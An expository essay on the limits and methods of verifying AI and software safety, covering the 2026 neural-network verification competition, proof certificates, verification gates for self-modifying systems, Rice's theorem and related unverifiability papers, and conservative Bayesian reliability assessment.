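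The theorem concerns the worst case and does not predict how long any particular network will take to verify. The 2026 competition included 100 networks that Edoardo Manino had generated from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all 100.

### What verifiers can prove in 2026

Katz and colleagues tried their method on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that advises an aircraft how to turn when another comes near. Each network has 300 ReLUs, five inputs describing the aircraft's situation, and five outputs that score the possible pieces of advice. One property limits the score for "clear of conflict" whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The original runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, tools had 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of network and property. Three tools settled all 186,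 proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in 47. One of the three, PyRAT, took less than six seconds on each of the first fifty.

The competition has grown since 2025, when Kaulen and colleagues counted eight teams and 16 main benchmarks. Thirteen tools took part in 2026, and the 24 main benchmarks contained 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It solved all 1,080 instances from a single set of tiny text classifiers, which raised its share slightly. Without them the figure is 91 per cent. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool that computes linear bounds and never splits, found only 544 proofs, which suggests that nearly three in four of the winner's proofs needed more than linear bounds.

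The winner's results on some of the benchmarks show how much depends on the type of network and property:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that the property covers | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | ranges of aircraft states | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | the whole bounded state space | 6 | 6 | 0 |
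| Text classifiers | 4,000 | reworded versions of a sentence | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Indoor object recognition | 466,000–7.4 million | tiny camera movements | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| TinyImageNet image classifiers | 3.6 million | small changes to one image | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | small changes to one image | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | changes to one image | 18 | 0 | 0 |

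Most of these properties are *local*, meaning they require the network's answer to stay the same in a small region around one known input. In the object recognition benchmark, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree. Such a proof covers infinitely many images but leaves out nearly all the images a robot will encounter. The controller certificates are much closer in form to the braking rule because they cover every state, but the networks they certify are among the smallest in the competition.

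Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen trained image classifiers this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. When every colour value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255, the better of two networks classified 83.5 per cent of the original images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the answer stable for 66.0 per cent. With changes of up to 8 steps, the figures for the corresponding network were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. Across six such networks, α,β-CROWN left 5 per cent of the 60,000 properties undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

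Frontier language models are far beyond this range. They are transformers, and the vision transformers on which the winner left 77 of 200 properties open have at most 76,000 parameters. Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model by current standards, has 7.6 billion, or 100,000 times as many. The competition does include text, but the verifier covers only a network of about 4,000 parameters. A language model first turns a sentence into numbers, and the small network uses 30 numbers to decide, for instance, whether the user is asking if the chatbot is human. A proof also needs a formal specification, and nobody has a formal definition of, say, harmful advice.

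### Verifying outputs and checking proofs

In guaranteed safe AI, the verifier can check each output of a language model before anyone acts on it, so no proof about the model's weights is required and the model's size makes no difference. In one of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples, a language model translates a program from C into Rust, and the verifier must show that the two programs do the same thing and that the new one is free of certain security flaws. This approach works for outputs with an exact meaning, such as programs and circuit designs, but much less well for advice in ordinary language.

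The model can also supply the proof along with the output. A *proof certificate* records a proof in enough detail for a simple program, the *checker*, to confirm every step. For the two-input network above, the certificate would list the two cases and, for each, the inequalities to add. When x₁ ≥ x₂, these are x₁ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ 0, which sum to x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1. The checker confirms that the two cases cover all inputs and that the additions are correct. This check is valid however the verifier found the split, even if the verifier has bugs. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a checker for formal proofs takes a few hundred lines of code. A user still has to trust those lines, the description of the network and the axioms of the logic.

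The competition results show why certificates would help. Tools can report a proof without supplying it. The organisers marked 94 answers from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, and one from the winner as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, 77 more than the winner, and received full marks because nobody found a counterexample to any of them. The organisers marked ten of ACT's answers wrong elsewhere in the competition. Certificates for the 77 extra proofs would show whether ACT has a better method or a bug. Ladner and colleagues name such certificates as a long-term goal for the competition.

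Some proofs that no violating input exists will be too long to be practical. Such a proof may have to list exponentially many cases, and most complexity theorists believe that for some networks no short proof of any kind exists.

A checker applies the same rules to every proof, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues described strong guarantees as very expensive even for fairly simple software, because the work required highly specialised people. They expected AI to take over much of this work and outlined a way to train models for it. One model translates informal mathematics into formal statements while another tries to prove them, and the successes that the checker confirms become training data for both.

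The 2026 competition offers some evidence of how much work it takes to build a verifier. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak made Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. It came second, solving 3,108 instances with no answers marked wrong. The winner had grown out of a series of research papers going back to 2018. Vibecheck draws on several published techniques, including some of the winner's, so the comparison understates the work needed to start from nothing. It also provides little evidence of how much work a proof takes once the verifier exists. The worst-case computation still doubles with each undecided ReLU, and people still have to decide what the specification should be.

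### Gates for systems that modify themselves

Some advocates of proof argue that statistical methods face an additional problem when a system keeps changing. A system that repeatedly adjusts its own weights needs a *gate*, a procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed change, and the gate's errors add up. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate can limit the total risk without bringing improvement to an end. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe change at step n, and TPRₙ (the *true positive rate*) the probability that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens requires that

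> δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite, and TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + … is infinite.

Suppose the gate scores each change, and the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, with the safe mean one standard deviation higher. To accept only one in a million unsafe changes, the gate must set its threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the unsafe mean. That is 3.75 standard deviations above the safe mean, so the gate accepts only about 87 in a million safe changes. A gate that accepted no unsafe changes and recognised half of the safe ones would accept 500,000 in a million safe changes.

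Scrivens proves a general version for distributions that overlap enough. In this version, TPRₙ is at most C·δₙ^β for constants C and β < 1. If δₙ shrinks like 1/nᵖ with p > 1, some choice of β gives the bounds on TPRₙ a finite sum, and the system eventually stops improving. Scrivens notes that this result may not apply if δₙ shrinks more slowly, for instance like 1/(n ln² n), but the limit over a million steps still does.

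Scrivens's alternative is a gate based on verification. It starts from weights θ₀ already shown to be safe with a margin m. For example, a robot with those weights might stay at least m away from every obstacle in a list of scenarios. If changing the weights by a distance r moves the robot's path by at most L·r, then any weights closer to θ₀ than m/L are also safe. The gate accepts exactly those weights, which form a ball around θ₀, so it never accepts a change that is unsafe in those scenarios.

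The contrast between the two kinds of gate depends heavily on the assumption that safe and unsafe changes overlap. The ball gate also accepts some changes and rejects others, so the theorem would apply to it if safe and unsafe weights overlapped in the required sense. They do not, because the ball contains only safe weights. If the weights determine whether a system is safe, safe and unsafe changes can overlap only in a summary that leaves information out, such as a single score. The theorem therefore limits any gate that relies on such a summary. A classifier that also received the distance from θ₀ could do everything the ball gate does.

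A statistical gate can also satisfy both of Scrivens's conditions if it runs more tests at later steps. Suppose a change counts as unsafe if the resulting system violates its specification at a rate of 0.001 or more. The gate runs fresh, independent tests on each proposed system and accepts it only if it passes all of them. The first step takes the 2,995 tests of the zero-failure bound, and step n takes enough tests to keep δₙ, the chance of accepting an unsafe change, below 0.05/n². The millionth step takes about 30,600 tests, and the sum of the δₙ over all steps stays below 0.09. A system that never violates its specification always passes, so the gate keeps accepting improvements as long as a fixed share of the safe changes produce such systems. As before, the tests support only a probabilistic specification.

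The ball gate also has difficulties with large networks. Scrivens tested it on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, by adding 147,456 parameters and adjusting only those. A change counted as safe if the model's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 random changes inside the ball were safe. But Scrivens calculated L from 100 random probes and multiplied it by five as a precaution, so the claim of zero false acceptances relied on a statistical estimate. Scrivens claims an unconditional guarantee only for systems with up to 17,408 adjustable parameters.

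Scrivens's measure of success also counts accepted changes, not how much the system improves. The gate can accept changes indefinitely if they all stay within the original ball. But for a network the size of Qwen-7B, Scrivens calculates that only about two fine-tuning steps fit inside that ball. Going further means moving to a new ball, and somebody must first establish that the weights at its centre are safe.

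## The case that no general certificate is possible

Advocates of the fourth position accept that testers have bounded the failure rates of some systems and that verifiers have proved exact rules about others, but deny that any method can determine for every system whether it meets its safety specification. They have in mind tasks like that of a regulator who must approve or reject whatever programs companies submit. Their main evidence is a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Several recent papers apply it to AI or add related results from logic.

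### Rice's theorem

A program may run forever on some input and return nothing. A property of programs is *semantic* if it depends only on what a program returns for each input. "Never returns a force below 9,000 newtons when the obstacle is nearer than 20 metres" is semantic, while "has fewer than 100 lines" is not, because it depends on how the program is written. A property is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others lack it.

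> Rice's theorem: for any non-trivial semantic property, no algorithm correctly decides, for every program, whether the program has it.

The proof relies on the *halting problem*. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program M and input w, whether M eventually stops when run on w. If such an algorithm existed, someone could write a program that applies it to the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts.

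Suppose now that a verifier could decide the braking rule for every program. To find out whether M stops on w, its owner would write this controller:

1. Ignore the distance and speed, and run M on w.
2. If M stops, return a force of zero.

If M runs forever, the controller never returns a force, so it never returns one that is too small, and it obeys the rule as worded. If M stops, the controller breaks the rule. By checking the controller, the verifier would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such verifier exists. The same proof works for any other non-trivial semantic property if step 2 copies a program that differs on that property from a program that never returns anything.

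A controller that freezes is hardly safe, but the proof also works for one that never freezes. This *clock controller* receives t, the number of the current reading, as an additional input. It runs M on w for only t steps, then returns 9,000 newtons if M is still running and zero if M has stopped. It therefore responds to every reading, and it obeys the rule at all readings if and only if M never stops.

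Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that is sound, complete and certain to finish on every program. It allows a sound verifier that sometimes answers "unknown", and a search that eventually finds every violation by running the program on more and more inputs for more and more steps. No search can eventually find a sound proof for every program that obeys the rule, because running the two searches side by side would decide every case. So for any fixed set of true axioms that a computer can list, some programs obey the rule but can't be proved to do so from those axioms.

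### One system and all systems

A particular system may still be verifiable even though no verifier handles every system. Undecidability applies to a class of programs, not to a single program. For any single controller, either an algorithm that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer, and the difficulty is knowing which.

A single program can, however, be safe even though particular axioms cannot prove that it is. For example, a controller could brake correctly while it searches for a proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic (PA), and release the brakes if it finds one. At each sensor reading, it checks whether one more number encodes such a proof. If PA is consistent, the controller always obeys its braking rule, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem PA cannot prove this. Stronger axioms can, and an engineer could also remove this obstacle to a proof in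 PA by deleting the search.

A verifier can also handle every member of a restricted class. The ReLU networks of the previous section have a fixed number of operations and cannot loop, so they cannot run an arbitrary program M. For these networks, branch and bound on the signs of the ReLU inputs decides every linear specification, given enough time.

The importance of Rice's theorem depends on who chooses the system. A developer can pick a design that comes with a proof. But a regulator who accepts any kind of program must either leave some harmless ones undecided or require developers to supply proofs and reject harmless programs that lack them.

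### Gumbau Mezquita on finite machines

*Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) introduced the term "unverifiability" to this debate. It applied the term to a regress in which a proof is only as reliable as the person or program that checks it, the checker must itself be checked, and so on. Confidence can therefore grow but never reach 100 per cent. Yampolskiy also quoted David Jilk's conclusion that there is no general automated procedure for verifying that an agent absolutely conforms to a set of rules. The regress is a good reason to keep the checker small and list it among a certificate's assumptions, but it does not make certificates worthless. Yampolskiy expected that probabilistic methods could provide as much assurance as people are willing to pay for.

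Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no algorithm can certify an AGI infallibly, completely and in a practical amount of time. He defines AGI as a system that can carry out any computation and rewrite itself without limit. He credits Yampolskiy with the term "unverifiability" and tries to define it precisely. He divides verifiers into those that cover infinitely many inputs, which he considers ruled out by the theorems of Rice and Gödel, and those that work within a finite world.

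His argument for the finite world uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. A *finite structure* is a finite set of objects with relations between them, such as a table of what each memory cell of a computer holds at each of a thousand time steps. A *first-order sentence* describes structures using "and", "or", "not", "for every object" and "for some object".

By Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no algorithm can list exactly the first-order sentences that are true in all finite structures if the language has at least one relation between pairs of objects.

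The proof turns a program M into a sentence stating that the memory begins in M's starting state, each step follows from the one before by M's rules, and M eventually stops. If M stops after a million steps, a structure with a million time steps makes the sentence true. If M never stops, no finite structure makes it true, so its negation is true in all of them. Someone with a list of all sentences true in every finite structure could run M while reading the list. Eventually either M would stop or the negation would appear, which would solve the halting problem.

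Gumbau Mezquita infers that nobody can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations. He grants that exhaustive search can decide safety in any one fixed finite structure. This is a large concession, because it covers any system on a given computer with a given amount of memory. Structures of every size matter when, for example, a traffic protocol has to keep any number of cars apart. Even then, the theorem concerns an algorithm for all sentences, and many single sentences are easy to prove. For example, a short induction on the number of cars proves that every finite queue of cars has a last car.

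He replies that the search may take too long. Checking a fixed structure is *PSPACE-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with polynomial memory (memory that grows as a fixed power of the input size). He compares it to chess, a finite game with about 10⁴⁴ positions, which exhaustive search could solve in principle but not in practice. The comparison is fair, but he overstates the theorem when he concludes that some specifications have no sub-exponential procedure if P ≠ PSPACE. That assumption rules out only polynomial-time procedures, and many growth rates lie between polynomial and exponential. PSPACE-hardness, like the NP-completeness of verifying ReLU networks, is also only a worst-case result.

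### The step through Gödel

Gumbau Mezquita's treatment of Gödel contains a plain error. He argues that the designer of a proof system must choose between two logics, each with a drawback. First-order logic has a complete set of proof rules, but he writes that it is too weak for reasoning about an AGI and "does not contain PA". *Second-order logic*, which can also quantify over sets of objects, can describe the natural numbers exactly but has no complete set of proof rules.

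PA, however, is a first-order theory. All its axioms are first-order sentences, including the infinitely many that express induction, one for each property. His remark stems from the fact that first-order axioms cannot single out the natural numbers. Any such axioms that are true of 0, 1, 2 and so on are also true of *non-standard* structures, which contain further elements beyond all of these. PA's proofs are still reliable, because whatever PA proves holds in every structure that satisfies its axioms, including the natural numbers. The confusion may come from his notation, which uses "PA" for the structure of the natural numbers rather than for a set of axioms.

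Correcting the error removes the dilemma but not the incompleteness. Gödel's theorem applies directly to first-order PA, and to every consistent extension of it whose axioms a computer can list, so each leaves some arithmetical truths unproved. A certifier may not need those truths. For a ReLU controller in exact arithmetic, the braking rule involves only real numbers, addition, multiplication and comparison. Alfred Tarski found a method that decides every first-order statement of this kind, and Gumbau Mezquita himself cites this result to explain why his argument does not apply to "narrow" AI.

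### When the system rewrites itself

The more original part of his paper concerns systems that modify themselves. He represents the modification by a rule Φ that turns each program x into its successor Φ(x). For a safety property P, he asks whether an algorithm can decide, for every x, whether x and Φ(x) have the same status, both safe or both unsafe. He assumes that what the successor does depends only on what x does, that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and that a program that never returns anything is unsafe and has an unsafe successor. Under these assumptions, having the same status as one's successor is a non-trivial semantic property, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide it.

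From this he draws a stronger conclusion, that even when a program is known to be safe, no algorithm can decide whether its successor will be. His own example contradicts this. In it, P is the property of returning an answer for every input, and Φ turns any program into one that returns no answer except possibly on input 0, so no successor has P. An algorithm that always predicts the successor will lack P is therefore never wrong. The original question is undecidable in this example because no algorithm can decide whether the present program has P, which the stronger conclusion assumes is known.

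The conclusion does hold for some other choices of Φ. Suppose every controller in a family obeys the braking rule and also logs the code and input of some program M, and Φ replaces each controller with the clock controller for its M. Every present controller is then safe, and its successor is safe if and only if M never stops. No algorithm can predict this for the whole family. An engineer would forbid such an update, and Gumbau Mezquita agrees that limiting Φ to a small set of permitted changes can take a system outside his theorem, though it reduces the system's capacity for self-improvement. Scrivens's gate, which accepts only weights inside a ball already shown to be safe, is a limit of this kind.

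The certificate could also be renewed with a new check after each change. Gumbau Mezquita objects that checking takes time. If the new version starts work at once, it acts without a certificate until the check ends, and if it waits, the system is unavailable. An overnight wait is acceptable for a braking controller that receives a new version twice a year, but it would end self-modification in a system that rewrites itself every second.

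He also does not think one AGI could supervise another. A supervisor able to understand everything the first system does would itself be an AGI, so it would need a supervisor too. His theorem assumes that every supervisor also rewrites itself. A proof checker of a few hundred lines does not rewrite itself, and it can check a proof about a far more complicated system if someone or something has found the proof.

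He is equally sceptical of testing. For any scheme that inspects a finite set of inputs fixed in advance at each stage, he constructs an evolving system that behaves correctly on those inputs and wrongly on all others, so it always passes. This system is the contrived controller g rebuilt at each stage, and the argument is equally valid against a universal specification. The argument does not work against the zero-failure bound, because statistical testers draw their inputs at random after the system is fixed, and a system that is wrong almost everywhere would fail their first test.

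### Hasan on complexity

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, looks for a limit on verification in the amount of information a verifier has to handle. He encodes a single interaction as a bit string x containing the input, the system's output and the policy. P(x) means that the output complies with the policy on that input.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A very short program can print a million zeros, so their complexity is very low, but a record of a million coin tosses almost always has a complexity close to a million bits. Hasan assumes that for infinitely many lengths, at least a fixed fraction of all strings of that length are compliant. Since only a small fraction of strings can be compressed by more than a few bits, there must be compliant strings of arbitrarily high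 complexity.

Let T be a set of axioms from which only truths follow and whose proofs a computer can list. Hasan proves that for every large enough n, T proves no statement of the form

> P(x) and K(x) > n.

Suppose T proved such a statement for n = 1,000,000. A program could then go through T's proofs in order, stop at the first one that proves a statement of this form for that n, and print its x. The program needs a fixed number of bits for the search, perhaps 10,000, and about 20 more for n. So x would have a complexity of at most 10,020, even though T had proved that it was over a million. This is impossible because T proves only truths. Gregory Chaitin made this argument in 1974 for statements without P(x).

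Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant instances above any given complexity does not follow from the theorem. The theorem rules out a proof that x both complies and exceeds that complexity, but a certificate needs only a proof of P(x), the claim that x complies. Suppose x records a distance of 12 metres, a speed of 9 metres per second, a force of 9,500 newtons, the braking rule, and a camera image containing a million random bits. T cannot prove that x is so complex, but to prove that the output complies, it needs only the facts that 12 is less than 20 and that 9,500 is at least 9,000. More generally, whenever a program can check an output against a policy in finite time, axioms strong enough to describe that program's steps can prove every true P(x).

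He advises that each output carry its own proof certificate, as an alternative to universal verification. This is sensible, but his conclusion was about individual instances. If it were correct, T would have no proof to attach to the difficult ones.

### Accurate, trusted and at human level

Unlike Hasan's corollary, the theorem that Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, presented in 2026 does follow from its definitions. It concerns an AI system A that either answers a question or abstains, and it uses three terms in a strict sense:

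- A is *accurate* if it never gives a false answer. It may abstain as often as it likes.
- A is *trusted* by a group of people if they all assume that it is accurate.
- A reasons at *human level* if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, A also solves that problem with a probability above zero.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can have all three properties. In their main example, A receives the code of a program and must judge whether the program is "well-behaved", meaning that it stops on every input. An earlier version of the paper, *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), sets out a simple form of the argument for a system A that always finishes and involves no randomness. The program at its centre, Gödel_program, works as follows:

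1. Run A on the code of Gödel_program.
2. If A answers "well-behaved", loop forever.
3. Otherwise, return 0 and stop.

A standard construction lets a program obtain its own code. If A answered "well-behaved", the program would loop forever and the answer would be false. An accurate A therefore never gives this answer. The program then always reaches step 3 and stops, so it is well-behaved. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can follow this argument to prove that the program is well-behaved. A can never give that answer, so it does not reason at human level.

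The full version allows A to be random or to run forever. Gödel_program now takes two inputs, a program P and a *trace* T, which is a step-by-step record of a run of A:

1. Check that T is a possible record of A running on P. If it is not, stop.
2. Check whether T ends with the answer "well-behaved". If it does not, return 0 and stop.
3. If it does, run P on the pair (P, T), put "Not" in front of the result and return that.

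The first two steps only inspect a finite record, so they always finish. Step 3 runs P only when A has classified P as well-behaved. If A is accurate, P then stops, so Gödel_program stops on every input. Suppose that some trace T showed A classifying Gödel_program as well-behaved. Given its own code and T, Gödel_program would reach step 3 and have to run itself on the same inputs before returning anything. It would never stop, and A would have been wrong. An accurate A therefore has no such trace, so it gives the correct answer, that Gödel_program is well-behaved, with probability zero.

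Panigrahy and Sharan emphasise that the result holds whether people's trust rests on proofs, empirical checks or both. A regulator who concludes after years of testing that A never errs is in the same position as one who has proved it. But statistical evidence normally supports a weaker conclusion. Someone who knows only that A errs on at most one in a million programs drawn from D cannot rule out that A errs on Gödel_program, and so cannot complete the proof. Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version for systems that give probabilities. If A always finishes and its stated probabilities are always within 0.25 of the truth, then A always abstains on some program that provably stops with a probability of at least 0.99. This version still requires A to be right, within the margin, about every program it judges, which is a universal specification.

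The same argument works under a time limit. Consider a program that runs A on the program's own code to find out whether it will still be running after a billion steps. If A answers yes, the program stops at once, and otherwise it loops forever. If A answered yes after a million steps, the program would stop long before the billionth, and A would be wrong. An accurate A must therefore abstain or take almost a billion steps, while a person who trusts A can prove in a few lines that the program will still be running after a billion steps. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the main result to other semantic properties, including whether a program ever enters a state defined as harmful, provided that A always finishes and never enters such a state itself.

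They define the three goals strictly and write that looser versions, which might be good enough for many practical purposes, could still be compatible. They also note that an accurate and trusted system could solve a vast number of interesting problems.

The theorem gives less support to the fourth position than its title might suggest. It allows A to be accurate and to have been proved accurate by people, as a program that always abstains can be. A certified reasoner cannot answer every question that its certifiers can, but this does not affect the braking controller, because nobody asks it about programs. The certifiers' advantage comes from one premise, "A is accurate". A can output the conditional statement that Gödel_program is well-behaved if A is accurate. Adding the premise to A produces a new system A′ that can answer the original question, but Panigrahy and Sharan point out that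 A′ has a Gödel_program of its own.

### Building systems that can be verified

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept Rice's theorem. They credit Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, with an earlier proof of the same kind, that no algorithm can decide for every AI system whether it would harm humans. They argue that such results concern arbitrary programs, whereas developers can start from a finite set of components and operations that they have proved to be safe, and combine them only in ways that preserve the proof. They see this as support for Tegmark and Omohundro's programme of building provably safe systems from proven parts.

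The simplest case is a network that always finishes running and takes inputs of L bits. Its safety is decidable because somebody could in principle run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and judge each output. This includes any language model with a fixed limit on the length of its input and output. But if the model accepts 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ full-length inputs, too many to test in practice.

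A *filter* avoids the search. Like the output checks in guaranteed safe AI, it checks each output before anyone acts on it, but it also replaces any output that breaks the specification with one known to comply. In the braking example, the filter raises any force below 9,000 newtons to 9,000 whenever the obstacle is nearer than 20 metres. The combined system obeys the rule whatever the network has learned, as long as the network finishes computing its output. The method needs an exact specification and a compliant output for every input. If the specification instead required the car to stop before reaching the obstacle, no force in the earlier example would satisfy it at a speed of 20 metres per second and a distance of 20 metres.

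In their 2024 preprint *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo and colleagues warn that an agent may run forever even if the language model inside it always halts. The agent program may call the model repeatedly until the model signals that the task is complete, and this signal may never come. They propose a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They add that halting only makes safety decidable, and that the system may still be unsafe.

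The limit has to cover the system's whole working life. The clock controller finishes its computation at every reading, but deciding whether it will always obey the braking rule is as hard as the halting problem. If it must shut down after a million readings, a tester can check them all. A guarantee that each run ends is therefore not enough when the number or length of the inputs is unbounded, and the title's claim that machines that halt "resolve" undecidability is too strong without this limit.

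Gumbau Mezquita replies that the restriction moves the difficulty without removing it, because even a finite system can take too long to check. The figures in the preprint support him. Melo and colleagues suggest about 2⁸⁰ as a tractable number of checks, but a computer with one megabit of memory has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ states. Even 2⁸⁰ checks would take about 38 million years at a billion per second. Exhaustive search is therefore impractical, and the proposal's practical value lies in filters and in components with reusable proofs, where the work does not grow with the number of inputs.

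He also argues that a certificate for one finite system does not extend to later versions if the system modifies itself. This is right if any change is permitted. But if every permitted change preserves the proof, as Melo and colleagues require of their building operations, the certificate extends to all later versions by induction. An agent that writes and runs its own code could follow this rule if a checker required a proof for each new piece of code. The checker would reject some harmless programs, because no fixed set of axioms is enough to prove every harmless program harmless.

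## The case for combining tests and proofs

Theorems about arbitrary programs have little bearing on an engineer who has a particular system, a proof about it and a record of its test drives. Supporters of combining tests and proofs believe that each covers the other's main weakness. A proof may rest on a false premise, and nobody can run enough tests to establish a very low failure rate. *Science of Safe AI* adds that formal verification often cannot handle properties without an exact mathematical form, and that test data may have little relevance to real use. Monitoring a system in operation is also limited, because the right answer is not known at the time.

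Test drives can expose false premises that nobody wrote down, so they are useful even when a proof covers inputs that no test drive reaches. Suppose a verifier has proved the braking rule for every input, but worn brakes deliver only two thirds of the commanded force. From 15 metres per second the car now needs 28 metres to stop instead of 18.75, and the first test stop from that speed exposes the problem. Now suppose the brakes work properly, but the controller has the fault from the earlier example, which affects one reading in two million, just above 14.2 metres per second. A test on 100,000 random readings has a 95 per cent chance of missing the fault, but a sound verifier will never approve the controller.

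Bensalem and colleagues describe a design process that uses both tests and proofs. Engineers first search a network for failures and attempt a formal proof only when they find none. Once the system is running, they use its records to estimate how likely it is to run without failure for a given period, such as the next hour. This order of work is sensible, but it doesn't determine how much confidence a proof and a test record justify together, which reliability researchers have a formula for calculating.

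### Software that may have no faults

A program is *perfect* if it meets its universal specification, which makes its failure rate exactly zero. Engineers can rarely be certain that a program is perfect, but they may have good reasons to assign a probability, θ, to its perfection. Such software is called "possibly perfect".

Even a moderate θ gives substantial assurance over a long period. Littlewood and Strigini's fleet of 1,000 aircraft, which just meets the aviation limit, has about a nine in ten chance of completing 30 years without a critical failure. If θ is 0.9, the fleet has at least the same chance before any testing. But in the remaining one in ten cases the system is faulty and could be much less safe than the aviation limit allows. It might even fail on its first flight, which tests are good at ruling out.

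*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) lists the kinds of evidence that can support such beliefs before testing: successful operation elsewhere, reuse of code that others have analysed in detail, and the quality of the development process and team. Its examples include the formal verification of seL4, the core of an operating system. The paper uses *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which the assessor states only the beliefs the evidence supports, considers every complete set of beliefs that agrees with them, and reports the worst result. Peter Bishop and colleagues (2011) and Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo (2013) had already solved special cases.

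### The conservative bound

Suppose the assessor believes only that the system is perfect with probability θ. If it is faulty, it passes each test independently with some unknown probability q. It then passes n tests in a row with probability qⁿ, whereas a perfect system always passes. Before testing, the probability of n passes is therefore θ + (1 − θ)qⁿ, and the probability of n + m passes has the same form. Dividing the second by the first gives the probability of m further passes after n passes. Since the assessor does not know q, the guaranteed probability is the lowest value for any q:

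> minimum over q of (θ + (1 − θ)qⁿ⁺ᵐ) / (θ + (1 − θ)qⁿ).

An assessor who spreads belief over several values of q cannot get a result below the minimum, c. The numerator is at least c times the denominator for every q, and this remains true when both are averaged over any mixture of values.

Take θ = 0.9 and m = n, and write u for qⁿ. The fraction becomes

> (0.9 + 0.1u²) / (0.9 + 0.1u).

The chance that a system that has passed n tests will pass n more is 1 when u is 0 or 1, and reaches its minimum of about 0.974 when u is about 0.487. This minimum is the same whether n is a hundred or a billion. In the worst case, a faulty system has a failure rate of about 0.72/n. A system with a much higher rate would probably have failed already, and one with a much lower rate would probably pass the next n tests too.

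The guarantee weakens as it covers more future tests. With the same θ, it is 99.6 per cent for the next n/10 tests and 92.7 per cent for the next 10n. For an unlimited future it falls to θ itself, 90 per cent. Testing does not raise that last figure, because a faulty system with a tiny failure rate is almost as likely to pass n tests as a perfect one.

Calculus shows that the probability of failing one further test is at most (1 − θ)/(eθn), where e is about 2.718. If each test is one hour of flight and θ is 0.9, about 41 million failure-free hours bring this below one in a billion. If θ is 0.999, 368,000 hours are enough, and 42 copies of the system can accumulate them in a year. The zero-failure bound required three billion hours, but it supports a different statement, which holds regardless of what anyone believed before the tests.

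If θ is zero, the fraction reduces to qᵐ, which approaches zero as q does, so its lower bound is zero. The assessor can then suppose that the system nearly always fails and passed its tests by extreme luck. However many tests it passes, the assessor has stated no other belief that would better explain the passes. Littlewood and Strigini's observer with "no opinion" got even odds from the same record, but only by assuming a particular distribution of belief over the possible failure rates, which a conservative assessor does not accept without evidence.

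A single failure has a similar effect because it proves that the system is not perfect. If θ was the assessor's only stated belief, the guarantee drops to zero and no number of later passes restores it. Salako and Muhammad show what else the assessor would need to believe for the guarantee to recover. In one of their examples, the assessor assigns a 90 per cent probability to no faults, 9 per cent to a failure rate of at most one in a million, 0.9 per cent to a rate between that and one in 100,000, and the remainder to anything worse. After one failure, the guaranteed chance of passing the next 10,000 tests can rise with further passes, but never above 90.5 per cent. If the two boundaries are instead one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, the guaranteed chance never exceeds 0.0045 per cent.

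### Where θ comes from

The obvious objection is that testing cannot measure θ, the probability on which the calculation depends. A perfect system and one that fails once in 10¹⁵ runs will produce the same results in any practical test campaign.

Supporters can reply that θ should come from the proof. Suppose a proof of the braking rule relies on three premises: the verifier has no relevant bug, the description it used matches the network installed in the car, and the car's chip computes as the proof assumes. If each premise has at most a 2 per cent chance of being false, θ is at least 94 per cent, even if the premises tend to fail together. Engineers can then reduce each of these chances separately, for example by having a small independent program check the proof.

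The record of earlier projects is another possible source of evidence. If 50 comparable systems had comparable proofs and nobody ever found a violation in any of them, the zero-failure bound would imply, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 6 per cent of such systems have a fault that shows up in use. This count would miss faults that have not yet appeared, and a new type of network may have no comparable predecessors.

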